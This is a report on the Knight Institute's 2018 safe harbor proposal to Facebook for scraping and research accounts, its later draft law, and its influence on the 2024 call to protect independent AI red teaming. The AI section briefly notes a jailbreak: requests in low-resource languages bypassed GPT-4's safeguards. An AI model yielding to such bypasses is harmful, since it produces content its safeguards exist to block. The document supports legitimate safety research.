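# The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2018 Safe Harbor Proposal and Its Use as a Precedent for AI Research

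## What did the Knight Institute ask Facebook to do in 2018?

In August 2018, the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University asked Facebook to add a safe harbor to its terms of service for journalists and researchers who studied the platform using methods that Facebook forbade. The Institute is a nonpartisan nonprofit that defends freedom of speech and the press in the digital age. A safe harbor is a rule that shields conduct from penalty or liability as long as stated conditions are met. Terms of service are a company's contract with its users, which the company can enforce by closing accounts or suing.

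Facebook turned the request down. The Institute then turned the idea into a draft federal law, which it published in 2022. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and 22 co-authors cited that draft when they asked AI companies to protect outsiders who test their systems.

### Two forbidden methods

The first method is automated collection, or scraping. *Web Scraping for Research* (2024) defines it as using software to capture, over the internet, data that a web page or app was built to use or display. Some visitor could therefore have read much of what a scraper gathers. But someone browsing Facebook sees a few posts at a time, chosen for that person, while a program can record many thousands. The researcher can then measure how far a story traveled and identify which pages spread it.

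A research account is an account created only to test how a platform responds to a given profile or behavior. Facebook's software decides what each user sees, and users cannot tell from their own feeds what they would see if they were older, Black, or conservative. An investigator can vary one such trait across several accounts and compare the results. The project TheirTube, which the Knight First Amendment Institute describes in its 2022 white paper, does this on YouTube with six accounts of different ideological leanings. Investigators have long done something similar offline, sending actors to pose as tenants to catch landlords who discriminate, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press points out in *Knight Institute's Facebook 'safe harbor' proposal showcases need for comprehensive CFAA reform* (2018).

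Facebook banned both methods. Its *Terms of Service* of April 19, 2018, for users who contracted with its Irish subsidiary, required people to use their everyday name, give accurate information about themselves and keep only one account. The terms also barred them from collecting data "using automated means (without our prior permission)" or helping others do so. A later American version has the same bans in the same words. Reporters could scrape data if Facebook gave permission, but they had to request it from the company they were investigating.

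### What a researcher risked

If a researcher broke these rules, Facebook could suspend or close their account, which could end the work of someone who studies Facebook. Facebook could also sue for breach of contract. Either Facebook or federal prosecutors could also bring a case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the US law against accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what is authorized.

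The CFAA was the most alarming of the three, and its reach was largely an accident of drafting. The Reporters Committee traces the law to the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which a teenager dials into a Pentagon computer and almost starts a nuclear war. President Reagan saw it at Camp David and asked his joint chiefs whether that could happen. Congress passed the CFAA in 1986 but did not properly define access "without authorization". Some courts later held that people who violate a site's terms by scraping it or opening fake accounts lack authorization, which puts those violations under the same statute as breaking into a military computer.

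Two prosecutions show how far the government was willing to stretch the law. One defendant was a security researcher who had found that AT&T's registration system for early iPads exposed its customers' email addresses, and who ran a program to collect thousands of them as proof. He served more than a year in jail before the case fell apart on appeal. The other was Lori Drew, who had used a fake MySpace profile to bully a teenage girl who then killed herself. A judge overturned her conviction. Neither defendant was a reporter and both won in the end, so the cases are weak evidence that a journalist would have gone to prison for scraping Facebook. They are better evidence that no lawyer in 2018 could have promised otherwise. (In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States*, though without settling whether a website's terms can still set the limits of authorization.)

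The Institute's lawyers acknowledged in their letter that they knew of no legal action by Facebook against a journalist or researcher over its terms of service, but they knew of several demands to stop. Techdirt's *Facebook Asked To Change Terms Of Service To Protect Journalists* (2018) reproduces long passages of the letter. At around the same time, Facebook executives were warning the news organization ProPublica that they would start enforcing the terms against a tool it used to study advertising on the site, according to Nieman Lab's *Facebook roadblocks ProPublica's ad transparency tool* (2019).

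The Institute's case therefore rested on the chilling effect, in which people change or abandon research because they fear penalties, whether or not anyone imposes them. Its lawyers had spoken to "a number of" journalists and researchers who had changed projects to comply with Facebook's terms, and to some who had dropped projects altogether. They gave no count, which would be hard to produce because abandoned investigations leave little trace.

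After the 2016 election, Cameron Hickey, who was working for the science correspondent of the PBS NewsHour, wrote software that recorded who had liked hundreds of Facebook pages, so that he could study misinformation. He then realized that this was scraping. He told the Washington Post, in a story that the Valley News reprinted, that he raised the question with the NewsHour's leaders, who decided the legal risk was too great. Although Facebook had not threatened him, Hickey switched to collecting the data by hand, which was slower and gave him less of it.

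### The letter and the amendment

The Institute sent its letter to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, on August 6, 2018. Executive director Jameel Jaffer and three other Institute lawyers, Alex Abdo, Ramya Krishnan and Carrie DeCell, signed it on behalf of five people: Hickey; Kate Conger, who covered technology for the New York Times; Kashmir Hill, an investigative reporter at Gizmodo Media Group; Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who later co-authored the 2024 proposal on AI; and Aviv Ovadya, former chief technologist at the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility. The lawyers attached a draft amendment to Facebook's terms and asked for an answer by September 7, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Facebook's terms of service obstruct important journalistic research*.

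To show what was at stake, the Institute listed recent investigations that it said had depended on "basic tools of digital investigation". An analyst at the Tow Center for Digital Journalism uncovered the true reach of Russian disinformation on Facebook. ProPublica revealed that advertisers of rental housing could use Facebook's ad system to exclude people by race, disability or gender. The New York Times exposed a trade in fake Twitter followers. The list is better evidence for the value of investigating platforms than for the need to use the two banned methods. ProPublica, for instance, began its work on housing in 2016 by buying a test advertisement.

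The Institute made its request while Facebook was under pressure to let less data out. In March 2018, the public had learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained profile information on millions of Facebook users. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Should journalists and researchers get a special exemption from Facebook's rules?* (2018), Mathew Ingram observed that the Institute was asking for permission to harvest data and create fake accounts, the same practices that had just brought Facebook into disgrace.

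The Institute did not accept that the Cambridge Analytica scandal justified the bans. When the letter went out, Krishnan said that Facebook did need to protect its users better but could do so without impeding investigations in the public interest, which were often how the public learned of privacy risks. The facts of the scandal support her position more than Ingram's comparison suggests. Cambridge Analytica's data came through what Gizmodo called an "official route" provided by Facebook, which a ban on scraping would not have closed. The comparison is stronger for fake accounts, because Russia's Internet Research Agency had used them, and a new research account can look the same from the outside as a new troll account.

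According to the letter's summary, as excerpted by Techdirt, the proposed amendment would let people scrape "publicly available data" or set up temporary research accounts for a piece of reporting or research without violating Facebook's terms, subject to four conditions.

1. The purpose of the project had to be to inform the general public about matters of public concern. The lawyers gave echo chambers, misinformation and discrimination as subjects that would qualify, and commercial data aggregation and targeted advertising as purposes that would not. "Matters of public concern" is a phrase with a history in First Amendment law, so whoever applied the condition would have had court decisions to go by.
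2. The project had to protect users' privacy. Researchers had to store the data securely and use it for nothing except informing the public. They could not sell it, license it or transfer it to a data broker or advertising network. And they could not disclose anything that would readily identify a user without that user's consent, unless the public interest in disclosure clearly outweighed the user's interest in privacy.
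3. Researchers had to take measures against misleading Facebook's users.
4. The project could not interfere with the proper working of Facebook, a condition that followed a ban already in the terms on anything that could "disable, overburden, or impair" the service.

The exception at the end of the second condition is the loosest part of the text. The reporter would be the first to weigh the public interest against someone else's privacy, and Techdirt readers quickly imagined how a bad reporter might do it. But if the exception were removed, a journalist who found a government minister running a network of fake pages could not have named the minister without consent.

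The third condition makes sense if it is meant to protect other users rather than Facebook. Otherwise it would seem to cancel half of the amendment, since a research account is a false persona by design. An account that only records which posts and advertisements it receives deceives only the company. A researcher whose account sent friend requests and started conversations would have been deceiving real people, and would have had to address that.

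The conditions applied to the project rather than to who the researcher was, so a blogger could qualify and a newspaper could fail to. Techdirt praised the draft for protecting "journalism rather than journalists", and Jaffer told the Columbia Journalism Review that the Institute was not asking Facebook to decide who counts as a journalist. The Institute was asking Facebook to judge each project's purpose and safeguards, which led to a separate dispute about who should make that judgment.

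The amendment's wording also mattered because it meant that the work it covered would not violate Facebook's terms at all. Facebook reserved suspension mainly for people who had "clearly, seriously, or repeatedly violated" its terms or policies, a suit for breach of contract needs a breach, and the broad reading of the CFAA depended on a broken term. A promise not to sue would have dealt with only one of these three risks. Facebook could still have closed the account, and a prosecutor could still have argued that the access was unauthorized. One sentence in a private contract would thus have removed much of the danger posed by a federal criminal statute, without action by Congress or a court.

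Facebook could also have taken back anything it granted this way. Under its April 2018 terms, the company could change the terms on 30 days' notice, and users who disliked a change could leave. A year-long investigation would have depended on Facebook's continued goodwill.

### Would it have covered Gizmodo's tool?

Hill's own dispute with Facebook is a good test of the wording. Facebook's "People You May Know" feature suggests new friends to users, and it had unnerved many of them by, for example, suggesting a psychiatrist's patients to one another. Facebook would not disclose the data behind any given suggestion. In January 2018, Hill and her colleague Surya Mattu released the PYMK Inspector, a free program that logged in as the user, checked their suggestions every six hours and saved them. According to Gizmodo's launch post, the password and results stayed on the user's own computer,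 and an outside firm, Trail of Bits, had reviewed the program's security.

Facebook objected the next day. It first complained that the program asked people for their Facebook passwords, which its terms then prohibited. Allison Hendrix, the company's head of platform policy, wanted the tool offline within a week. Facebook also told the reporters to delete their data, but they held none. Hill and Mattu changed the program so that people logged in on Facebook's own page. In February Hendrix replied that this was still not acceptable because Facebook prohibited automated data collection. Then the Cambridge Analytica story broke, and Facebook stopped writing. The tool was still up in August. The Institute later described all this as a cease-and-desist letter, but Hill and Mattu mention only conversations and emails in their own account. They did worry that Facebook might sue or ban Gizmodo from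 the site.

They would have easily met most of the amendment's conditions. They were reporting on a matter of public concern, they did not collect data centrally or sell it, they did not invent personas, and four checks a day per user would not strain Facebook's servers. They would have needed to be careful with names, because a list of suggested friends identifies people who never agreed to take part.

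The difficulty comes earlier, in the amendment's description of what it protects. A friend suggestion is hardly "publicly available data". Facebook's *Data Policy*, which has the same date as the April 2018 terms, describes public information as what anyone can see, even without an account, whereas a list of suggested friends appears only to one logged-in person. The profiles on the list may be public, but the fact that Facebook matched them to this user is not, and the study was entirely about those matches. The volunteers also used their own accounts rather than research accounts.

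In an August 2021 statement collected under *Facebook Should Lift Restrictions on Public-Interest Journalism and Research*, however, the Knight Institute maintained that the 2018 safe harbor would have permitted Ad Observer, a browser plug-in that let consenting users send New York University researchers the political ads Facebook had shown them. Those ads also came from individual users' screens, so if consent was enough for Ad Observer, it should probably have been enough for Gizmodo. But the Institute was interpreting the proposal three years after drafting it, and by then it was representing the researchers behind Ad Observer. Its co-counsel could also argue that advertising is public by nature, which nobody would say of friend suggestions.

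Even on the generous reading, the amendment would not have covered the original version of the tool, because it would have lifted the bans on scraping and research accounts but not the rule about passwords. It might have covered Hill and Mattu's own use of the revised version. But a volunteer who ran the tool out of curiosity about an ex's new girlfriend would have had trouble showing that they meant to inform the general public.

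The lawyers' text therefore left it unclear whether the safe harbor would cover Gizmodo, one of their own five clients. In the 2022 bill, they listed data that users voluntarily donate as a separate protected method, alongside scraping and research accounts. That would have protected Gizmodo's method, but not necessarily its collection of friend suggestions. The bill covered public information and advertisements, and would have covered friend suggestions only if the Federal Trade Commission chose to add them.

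## Why did Facebook refuse, and what became of the proposal?

Facebook said it rejected the safe harbor because it could not tell good-faith from bad-faith uses of scraping and research accounts. Mathew Ingram had raised a similar difficulty in the Columbia Journalism Review the day after the Institute sent its letter, asking who would decide which people deserved protection. He thought few might object if Facebook picked the researchers, but that letting a private company decide who is a journalist would be hugely controversial. He also asked what would stop bad actors from posing as journalists or researchers.

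Jameel Jaffer answered that Facebook would judge each project, not the person behind it. This deals with the problem of press credentials but creates a conflict of interest, because Facebook would have decided whether an investigation of Facebook served the public. Jaffer accepted that this arrangement carried risks but thought it better than blocking the work.

His answer is weaker against impostors, who would need a plausible project instead of a press card. Facebook had just dealt with such a case. Aleksandr Kogan, the Cambridge University psychologist whose app gathered the data that reached Cambridge Analytica, had presented it to users as a research app. The amendment would have given Facebook grounds to act against him once it learned that he had passed the data on, but by then Cambridge Analytica already had it.

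### "Mainly not true"

In Facebook's first public response, Campbell Brown, its head of news, said that journalists and researchers helped hold the company to account and that its rules "sometimes get in the way of this work". She did not say what Facebook would do about it. According to a summary by the First Amendment Coalition, the company also cited its "strict limits" on third parties' use of personal information and recommended that journalists use other available tools.

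Facebook and the Institute were still negotiating on June 12, 2019, when more than 200 researchers published an open letter supporting the Institute. The researchers replied "This is mainly not true" to Facebook's claim that other channels supplied the data (quoted in Knight First Amendment Institute, *More than 200 Researchers Support Knight Institute Call to Facilitate Research*, 2019). One signatory, the computer scientist Aleksandra Korolova, explained that Facebook shows each person something different, so researchers cannot study many parts of it rigorously without scraping, test accounts or large numbers of volunteers.

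People who want access will naturally say that they need it. But the record of Facebook's own tools, which the Knight First Amendment Institute assembled in its 2022 white paper, mostly bears them out:

- The Ad Library's data feed covered only ads about politics and social issues, and left out how advertisers had targeted them. It also missed tens of thousands of the political ads it was supposed to contain.
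- CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking popular posts, counted how many people reacted to a post but not how many saw it.
- Social Science One, a partnership with academics, took almost two years to deliver its first data. Several funders withdrew, and Facebook later admitted to major errors in the data.

The missing political ads are the most serious of these failures, because someone who has only the official tool cannot tell what it omits. Facebook could also withdraw its tools. After bad press based on CrowdTangle data, it broke up the team that had developed the tool. *Seeing the Digital Sphere* (Bode and Chapman, 2025) reports that Meta (the name of Facebook's parent company since 2021), Reddit and X have since eliminated data tools that were once widely available.

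### Could Facebook tell good faith from bad?

The Institute says Facebook considered the proposal for months before rejecting it. It gives no date for the rejection, and Facebook's reason is known only from the Institute's account of the talks.

The Institute's lawyers replied that the law already draws the distinction Facebook called impossible. The 1996 US health privacy law, HIPAA, allows research on very sensitive medical records, usually with patients' consent but sometimes without it. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has an exemption for scientific and historical research.

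These examples show that lawmakers can open sensitive data to researchers without opening it to everyone. They are weaker evidence of what Facebook could have done on its own. Before an American hospital releases identifiable records for research without patients' consent, a review board normally has to approve the waiver. The 2018 amendment did not provide for such a board. The European exemption eases the rules for researchers who handle personal data, but does not oblige a company to let them collect it.

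A better reply is that Facebook could have kept blocking every scraper it detected and looked into the purpose only when someone came forward to claim the exception, so it never had to recognize good faith from web traffic. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, makes similar exceptions for good-faith security research on its own products, although it grants that deciding which outsiders to allow is not easy. Mozilla's *Why Facebook's claims about the Ad Observer are wrong* describes this practice in response to a dispute in which Facebook knew whom it was dealing with.

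### The Ad Observer case

Laura Edelson, a doctoral student at New York University, and Damon McCoy, a professor there, ran Ad Observer, a plug-in that collected data donated by its users. Thousands of volunteers installed it, and it sent the researchers the political ads each volunteer saw, along with Facebook's explanation of why that person was seeing them.

Facebook warned the researchers in the summer of 2020, before the launch, that the plug-in would violate its terms. On October 16, 18 days before the presidential election, it sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that they take down the plug-in and delete the data by November 30. AFP reported in the Jamaica Observer's *Facebook seeks to block political ad targeting research* (2020) that Edelson publicly refused, saying people have a right to know how political ads are targeted.

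The two sides kept talking after the deadline passed, but on August 3, 2021, Facebook shut down the researchers' accounts. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, which represents Edelson and McCoy, Edelson had told the company only hours earlier that the two were studying disinformation about the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Facebook had been objecting to the plug-in for a year, so the January 6 project cannot explain the objection, but the timing looks like retaliation, and the project might explain why Facebook acted that day. Without accounts, Edelson and McCoy also lost access to CrowdTangle and the Ad Library's data feed, the official channels that Facebook had been recommending.

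Facebook defended the closures on privacy grounds. Clark (2021), writing for the company in *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, said that the plug-in evaded its detection systems and collected usernames, links to profiles and targeting information, some of which was not publicly viewable. He said it also collected data about users who had never installed it or agreed to the collection. He added that Facebook had acted in line with its privacy program under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency.

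Within two days, Samuel Levine, the acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, rejected the last of these reasons. He wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order allowed Facebook to make exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest, and noted that Facebook had since acknowledged this.

The complaint about users who had not consented was also weaker than it sounded, because those users were advertisers, including public pages that ran political ads, according to Protocol reporting cited by The Verge. Facebook declined to confirm or deny this to The Verge. Mozilla reviewed the plug-in twice before recommending it and found that it collected ads and their targeting details, but no personal posts or information about users' friends.

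Clark's other points are stronger. Targeting explanations are not public, and Mozilla's reviews do not rebut the charge of evading detection. He also pointed out that the researchers had declined Facebook's offer of its own targeting data from the 2020 election, which he called more comprehensive than theirs. But that data ended on November 3, 2020, so the researchers could not have used it to study the ads people saw in 2021.

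Clark acknowledged that the project "may be well-intentioned". Facebook knew who the researchers were, Ad Observer's code was public, and the two sides had been talking for a year. The researchers' good faith should therefore have been easy to recognize, which suggests that such difficulty was not the real obstacle to a safe harbor.

It is less clear that the 2018 amendment would have covered the plug-in. The Knight First Amendment Institute already maintained in an October 2020 statement, *Researchers, Knight Institute Condemn Facebook Effort to Squelch Research on Disinformation*, that it would. But the amendment did not mention data donation, and it covered only public data. Political ads arguably qualify, since Facebook publishes them in a library, but the explanation of why a particular user is seeing an ad appears only to that user. Read strictly, the amendment would have let Edelson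 and McCoy collect the ads but not the targeting information, which the official library lacked.

### What the Supreme Court settled

Two months before Facebook closed the accounts, the Supreme Court had made it much harder to treat a breach of a website's terms as a crime. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a license plate in a database that his job allowed him to use. On June 3, 2021, the Court ruled 6–3 that this did not violate the CFAA. Someone with access to a computer "exceeds authorized access" only by obtaining information from areas that are off-limits to him, such as particular files or folders, according to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*. The Court described the test as one of gates that are either up or down, so a person who is allowed into an area does not break this law by entering it for a bad reason.

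That reasoning favors researchers, since someone who scrapes pages open to any user has not passed a closed gate. But in its eighth footnote the Court declined to say whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether contracts and policies count too. In the white paper, the Knight Institute's lawyers wrote that a platform might exploit this uncertainty by rewriting a ban on scraping as a ban on entering the site in order to scrape, or by telling a particular researcher that she was no longer welcome. They were also unsure how courts would treat a researcher who got around a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out programs) or opened an account under an invented name.

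Some specialists were less worried. A commentator at the legal site Lawfare read the decision to mean that breaking a website's terms is not a crime, but wished the Court had been clearer about gates. *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, by a writer who has used and taught these research methods, predicts that courts will interpret "gate" narrowly. These specialists may well be right, but a newsroom lawyer in 2022 still could not have promised a reporter that they were.

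The ruling dealt with only one of the three risks that researchers faced. Platforms could still sue for breach of contract, and Facebook did not need the CFAA to cut off Edelson and McCoy's access.

### From a contract to a law

In January 2022, Alex Abdo and four co-authors proposed in the white paper that Congress create the protection Facebook had refused. A company can withdraw a contractual safe harbor, which it writes into its own terms, whenever it wants. The proposed statutory safe harbor would apply to every social media platform, and companies could not withdraw it.

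The draft would have protected people from civil claims and criminal liability for collecting certain information from a platform as part of a news or research project that met the law's conditions. This protection would have applied to breach of contract suits as well as liability under the CFAA and similar state laws. The conditions mostly followed those of 2018. Abdo and his colleagues added a ban on giving the data to government bodies or using it to help them with surveillance. They also replaced the loose public-interest exception of 2018 with a rule that researchers could identify a user without consent only if that user was a public official or public figure.

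The draft added data donation to the protected methods. It also covered public information, even if people had to log in to see it, and ads, along with whatever a platform told users about how those ads were targeted. The draft fit Ad Observer at least partly because Edelson and McCoy were among those who gave feedback on the proposal.

The draft also gave a new answer to Ingram's question about who decides. Researchers would first judge for themselves whether their project qualified. If a platform sued, they would have to prove to a court that it did, so an impostor could not rely on merely claiming to do research. A project that later turned out to be malicious would lose its protection. This is a better arrangement than letting Facebook rule on investigations of itself. But the burden of proof falls on the researcher, and the draft made no provision for legal bills, which may ruin a freelancer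 even if they win after two years of litigation.

The FTC would have had 180 days to define much of the detail, including what counts as publicly available information and as a reasonable measure to protect privacy. The lawyers reasoned that platforms differ and change, and that an agency can revise a definition more easily than Congress can. But researchers could not have known exactly what the law protected until the rules came out, and a later commission could have narrowed them.

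The 2022 draft would have let platforms keep their technical barriers and build new ones. Researchers who got past a barrier would have kept their immunity if they met the conditions, and the lawyers thought many could manage it because they work on a smaller scale than commercial scrapers. The draft also would not have stopped a platform from closing a researcher's account. The 2018 amendment was stronger on this point because it would have made the research compatible with Facebook's terms, removing the usual ground for suspension. The 2022 draft would have protected Edelson and McCoy from a lawsuit, which Facebook never filed, but not from the account closures that interrupted their work.

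### The bill in Congress

Before the white paper appeared, Senators Chris Coons, Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar had copied the safe harbor almost word for word into their draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act. They introduced the bill with Senator Bill Cassidy on December 21, 2022, about two weeks before that Congress ended, so it had no chance of passing.

Most of the bill set up a separate process for giving researchers access to platform data. Researchers at American universities and nonprofits could apply to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds research, for approval to study data held by the largest platforms. If the foundation approved a project, the platform would have to hand over the data. The FTC would then review the results before publication to check for personal information and trade secrets. The safe harbor in section 9 was open to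 anyone, including journalists, and required no such approval or review.

The U.S. Senate's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act* (2022) changed some of the Institute's text. It drops the ban on sharing data with government bodies and requires explicit consent from people who donate data. It also allows researchers to identify advertisers without their consent when the data concerns an ad. This would have addressed much of Facebook's complaint about Ad Observer if the people who had not consented were indeed advertisers.

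Coons reintroduced the bill in 2023. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, objected in *Senate Could Make User Data Less Secure with New Proposal* that it would create the conditions for "dozens of Cambridge Analytica-style data breaches", because hackers can break into even a well-meaning researcher's files. This objection has some force against making platforms hand over data they hold privately, but less against the safe harbor, which mainly concerns information that other users can already see.

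That version did not become law either. Coons and Cassidy introduced the current version, S. 3292, on December 1, 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee. It would still protect researchers who automatically collect public-facing information if they follow its privacy safeguards, according to Senator Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Cassidy, introduce bipartisan bill to boost social media transparency* (2026). In late August 2026 the bill had two cosponsors and had not come to a vote, according to PolicyRisk's *Platform Accountability and Transparency Act*. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027.

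In 2025 Coons also drafted the safe harbor separately, as an amendment to S. 1829, a bill on the sexual exploitation of children. This version, which the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee has posted, is narrower in that it bars only lawsuits by platforms, but it is otherwise the most carefully drafted of the series. Under it, collecting data in line with its conditions would not by itself count as unauthorized access, which would close the gap that the Supreme Court left. It also covers public information that a platform recommends to a particular person, which could well include the friend suggestions that Gizmodo studied. The Secretary of Commerce, who would write the detailed rules instead of the FTC, could not redefine "journalism" or "matters of public concern".

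### Europe's different route

The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires the largest platforms to give data to vetted researchers. It is closer to the main part of Coons's bill than to the Institute's safe harbor. Vetted researchers can obtain data that scraping could not reach, but the act does much less for researchers who fail the vetting or reporters who do not want to announce an investigation in advance.

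The act also requires these platforms to let qualifying researchers study data that is already public. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made such access too burdensome. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for several breaches of the act, including terms of service that prohibited eligible researchers from scraping its public data. The Institute had asked Facebook to relax the same kind of ban seven years earlier.

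## What did the 2024 call for AI research take from the Knight Institute, and what did it change?

Facebook had refused the safe harbor as a contract term, and Congress had not passed it as a law. On March 5, 2024, a group of AI researchers took up the idea. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) asked the makers of generative AI systems, which produce text or images on request, to protect outsiders who test those systems for flaws. The 23 authors also released an open letter, which soon had more than 300 signatures, according to ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools*, and eventually more than 350.

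The 2024 call was meant to protect independent evaluation, the testing of a released AI system by people whom its developer neither employs nor selects. Much of this work is red teaming, deliberately trying to make a system fail or behave badly to find its flaws. Zheng-Xin Yong, who co-wrote the call, had found that requests in languages with little digital text could bypass GPT-4's safeguards. To find such a flaw, a tester has to ask for material that the company's usage policy forbids. This also breaks the terms of service, so the company can close the tester's account or sue.

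### Seven companies' rules

Longpre and his co-authors compared the policies of seven companies. None had a full safe harbor for research on flaws beyond ordinary security bugs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Cohere had partial ones, and Google, Inflection and Midjourney had none.

The partial protections varied widely. Anthropic and Meta protected security research, such as finding a way into someone else's account, but reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Cohere allowed people to attack its system if they reported any forbidden output immediately, but it made no promise about lawsuits. OpenAI, which widened its policy after reading a draft of the paper, came closest to a full safe harbor.

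The companies were also vague about enforcement. Only OpenAI and Anthropic explained in any detail how they caught violations. Only Google and Inflection gave users some justification for a blocked request, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney had an appeals process.

To the authors' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. The authors withheld most details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot check what led to each suspension. They also said OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely.

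The 2024 paper also described a chilling effect. Some researchers waited to see what others got away with before starting. Some chose milder subjects, testing text when images might have been more revealing, and some showed their findings only to close contacts. These accounts came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, which they called "an imperfect sample" because it left out people who had avoided the work entirely. That omission probably makes the deterrence look smaller than it was. However, the participants were largely people asking for a change, and they gave no counts.

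Security researchers have worried about legal risk for longer, and some figures show how it affects their work. Amit Elazari, who has promoted standard legal terms for security researchers, quoted an interview study in which half the subjects named the CFAA as a primary source of risk. More than half of that group said they avoided some or all of the research that might fall under it.

### The two safe harbors

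The legal safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue good-faith researchers, meaning those who work to find and help correct flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. Longpre and his co-authors drafted model wording in which the company promises not to threaten or bring legal action against anyone who follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, which sets out how outsiders may look for flaws and when they may report and publish them. The company would treat the research as "authorized" under the CFAA and make no claim under DMCA section 1201, the US copyright provision against circumventing technical locks on protected works. It would also waive any of its own terms that prohibited the research.

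In return, researchers would test only the systems the company had listed and report flaws promptly. They would normally keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies.

The most important condition in "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" is that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. If the company sued anyway, the researcher could defend the work in court. But a company's promise not to sue does not bind anyone else, and generating some kinds of images is a crime in some places whatever the reason. The paper therefore calls for governments to provide guidance or a safe harbor of their own for such testing.

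The letter's signatories also asked for a safe harbor that would "indemnify" researchers, as quoted in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024). To indemnify someone normally means to cover their losses, but nothing in the model wording promises that. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues dropped the word from the abstract of *Position* (2024), the version they presented at a machine learning conference that July.

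As an example of the risk that a generative AI company would sue researchers, the 2024 call cited OpenAI's response to a copyright suit by the New York Times. OpenAI tried to get parts of the suit dismissed by characterizing the newspaper's testing of ChatGPT as hacking. But OpenAI was the defendant, so this is weak evidence that it would have sued an academic.

Suspension was the more immediate danger, and a promise not to sue does nothing about it. The technical safe harbor would protect good-faith researchers from account suspension and similar enforcement. Longpre and his co-authors sketched a procedure:

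1. Researchers register a project in advance. They name the investigators, their institution, the account they will use, the forbidden topics they intend to test and the timetable.
2. If the company's systems flag an account, the company checks it against the register. It can suspend an account that has no registration.
3. For a registered account, the company considers whether the institution is a recognized one, whether the violations fit the stated topics and dates, and whether the researcher has broken the disclosure rules.
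4. A company that still has concerns can suspend the account, but it then contacts the institution and explains why.
5. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer who applies published criteria within a set time, such as 30 days. If the research turns out to have been in good faith, the company restores the account.

The authors also suggested letting universities, nonprofits or the National AI Research Resource, a US government pilot that shares computing resources with researchers, make the first decision about which researchers to admit. Each partner would be responsible for any misuse by the researchers it admitted. Meta had already worked this way with the University of Michigan on access to social media data. The authors acknowledged that a company could choose only a few partners and leave out its critics.

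### The debt to the Knight Institute

Longpre and his co-authors described their legal safe harbor as "similar to" the one Alex Abdo and his colleagues had proposed for social media in a 2022 white paper. They cited that paper repeatedly but did not cite the 2018 letter to Facebook. According to VentureBeat, Longpre said that the Knight First Amendment Institute first proposed the idea in 2022, though the Institute dates its campaign to 2018. He also said the Institute had "asked social media platforms not to ban journalists", which fits its 2018 request to Facebook better than its 2022 request to Congress for a law.

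The group could still have learned of the 2018 proposal in other ways. The white paper describes it briefly, and Arvind Narayanan, one of the 23 authors, was among the five people on whose behalf the Institute wrote to Facebook and was a visiting senior research scientist at the Institute in 2022–2023. The Institute also published a summary of the 2024 proposal, by Narayanan and seven of his co-authors, on the day the letter came out. Some of the group therefore probably knew the earlier history, but these links do not show that it shaped the text.

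The 2024 call's clearest borrowing from the Knight Institute is the principle that protection should depend on how people do the research, not on who they are. The white paper also supplied the argument that this would not help malicious users, since they could not justify their conduct to a court afterwards. Longpre and his co-authors also took a warning from it, fearing that AI companies would restrict researchers as social media companies had.

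### The debt to security research

Most of the wording comes from another source, the promises that companies make to people who report security bugs. Facebook was early to make such promises. In December 2010 it clarified its policy on bug reports because the old wording could give the impression that it might retaliate, as Prince (2010) reported in *Facebook Updates Security Bug Disclosure Policy*. By the time Facebook told the Institute that it could not distinguish good faith from bad, it had been trying to reassure good-faith security researchers for years.

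Modern safe harbor terms for security research are close to the 2024 text. GitHub treats security research that follows its policy as "authorized" under the CFAA and the DMCA. Meta promises not to sue under either law, but only if it decides "in its sole discretion" that the researcher has complied with its terms. The Disclose.io project has offered companies standard wording, and TechTarget lists Dropbox and Mozilla among the organizations with safe harbor terms. The open letter also resembles Elazari's call in *Hacking the Law* (2018) for security researchers to unite and negotiate better terms. The 2024 authors thanked her for her feedback.

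In May 2022 the Department of Justice also directed federal prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research. It added that breaking a website's terms, for instance by using a pseudonym on a social network that bans them, was not enough by itself for federal charges. This eased one of the fears behind the 2018 letter. But it did not affect civil suits under the CFAA, as Mondaq pointed out, and those are the suits a company would bring.

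Longpre and his co-authors took the department's definition of good-faith security research and widened it to cover any unwanted behavior that a company's usage policy bans. This was their main departure from the security tradition. A chatbot that produces racist abuse may have no security flaw, and existing safe harbors mostly did not cover people who tested for such abuse.

### A draft law cited for a voluntary promise

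The 2024 call cited a draft statute but asked for voluntary commitments, the kind Facebook had refused to make. There was some reason to expect a better answer from AI companies. Many prominent ones had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, and several already protected security researchers. Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues also argued, in *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, that a company could learn how to turn reports of harm into fixes by running a safe harbor program.

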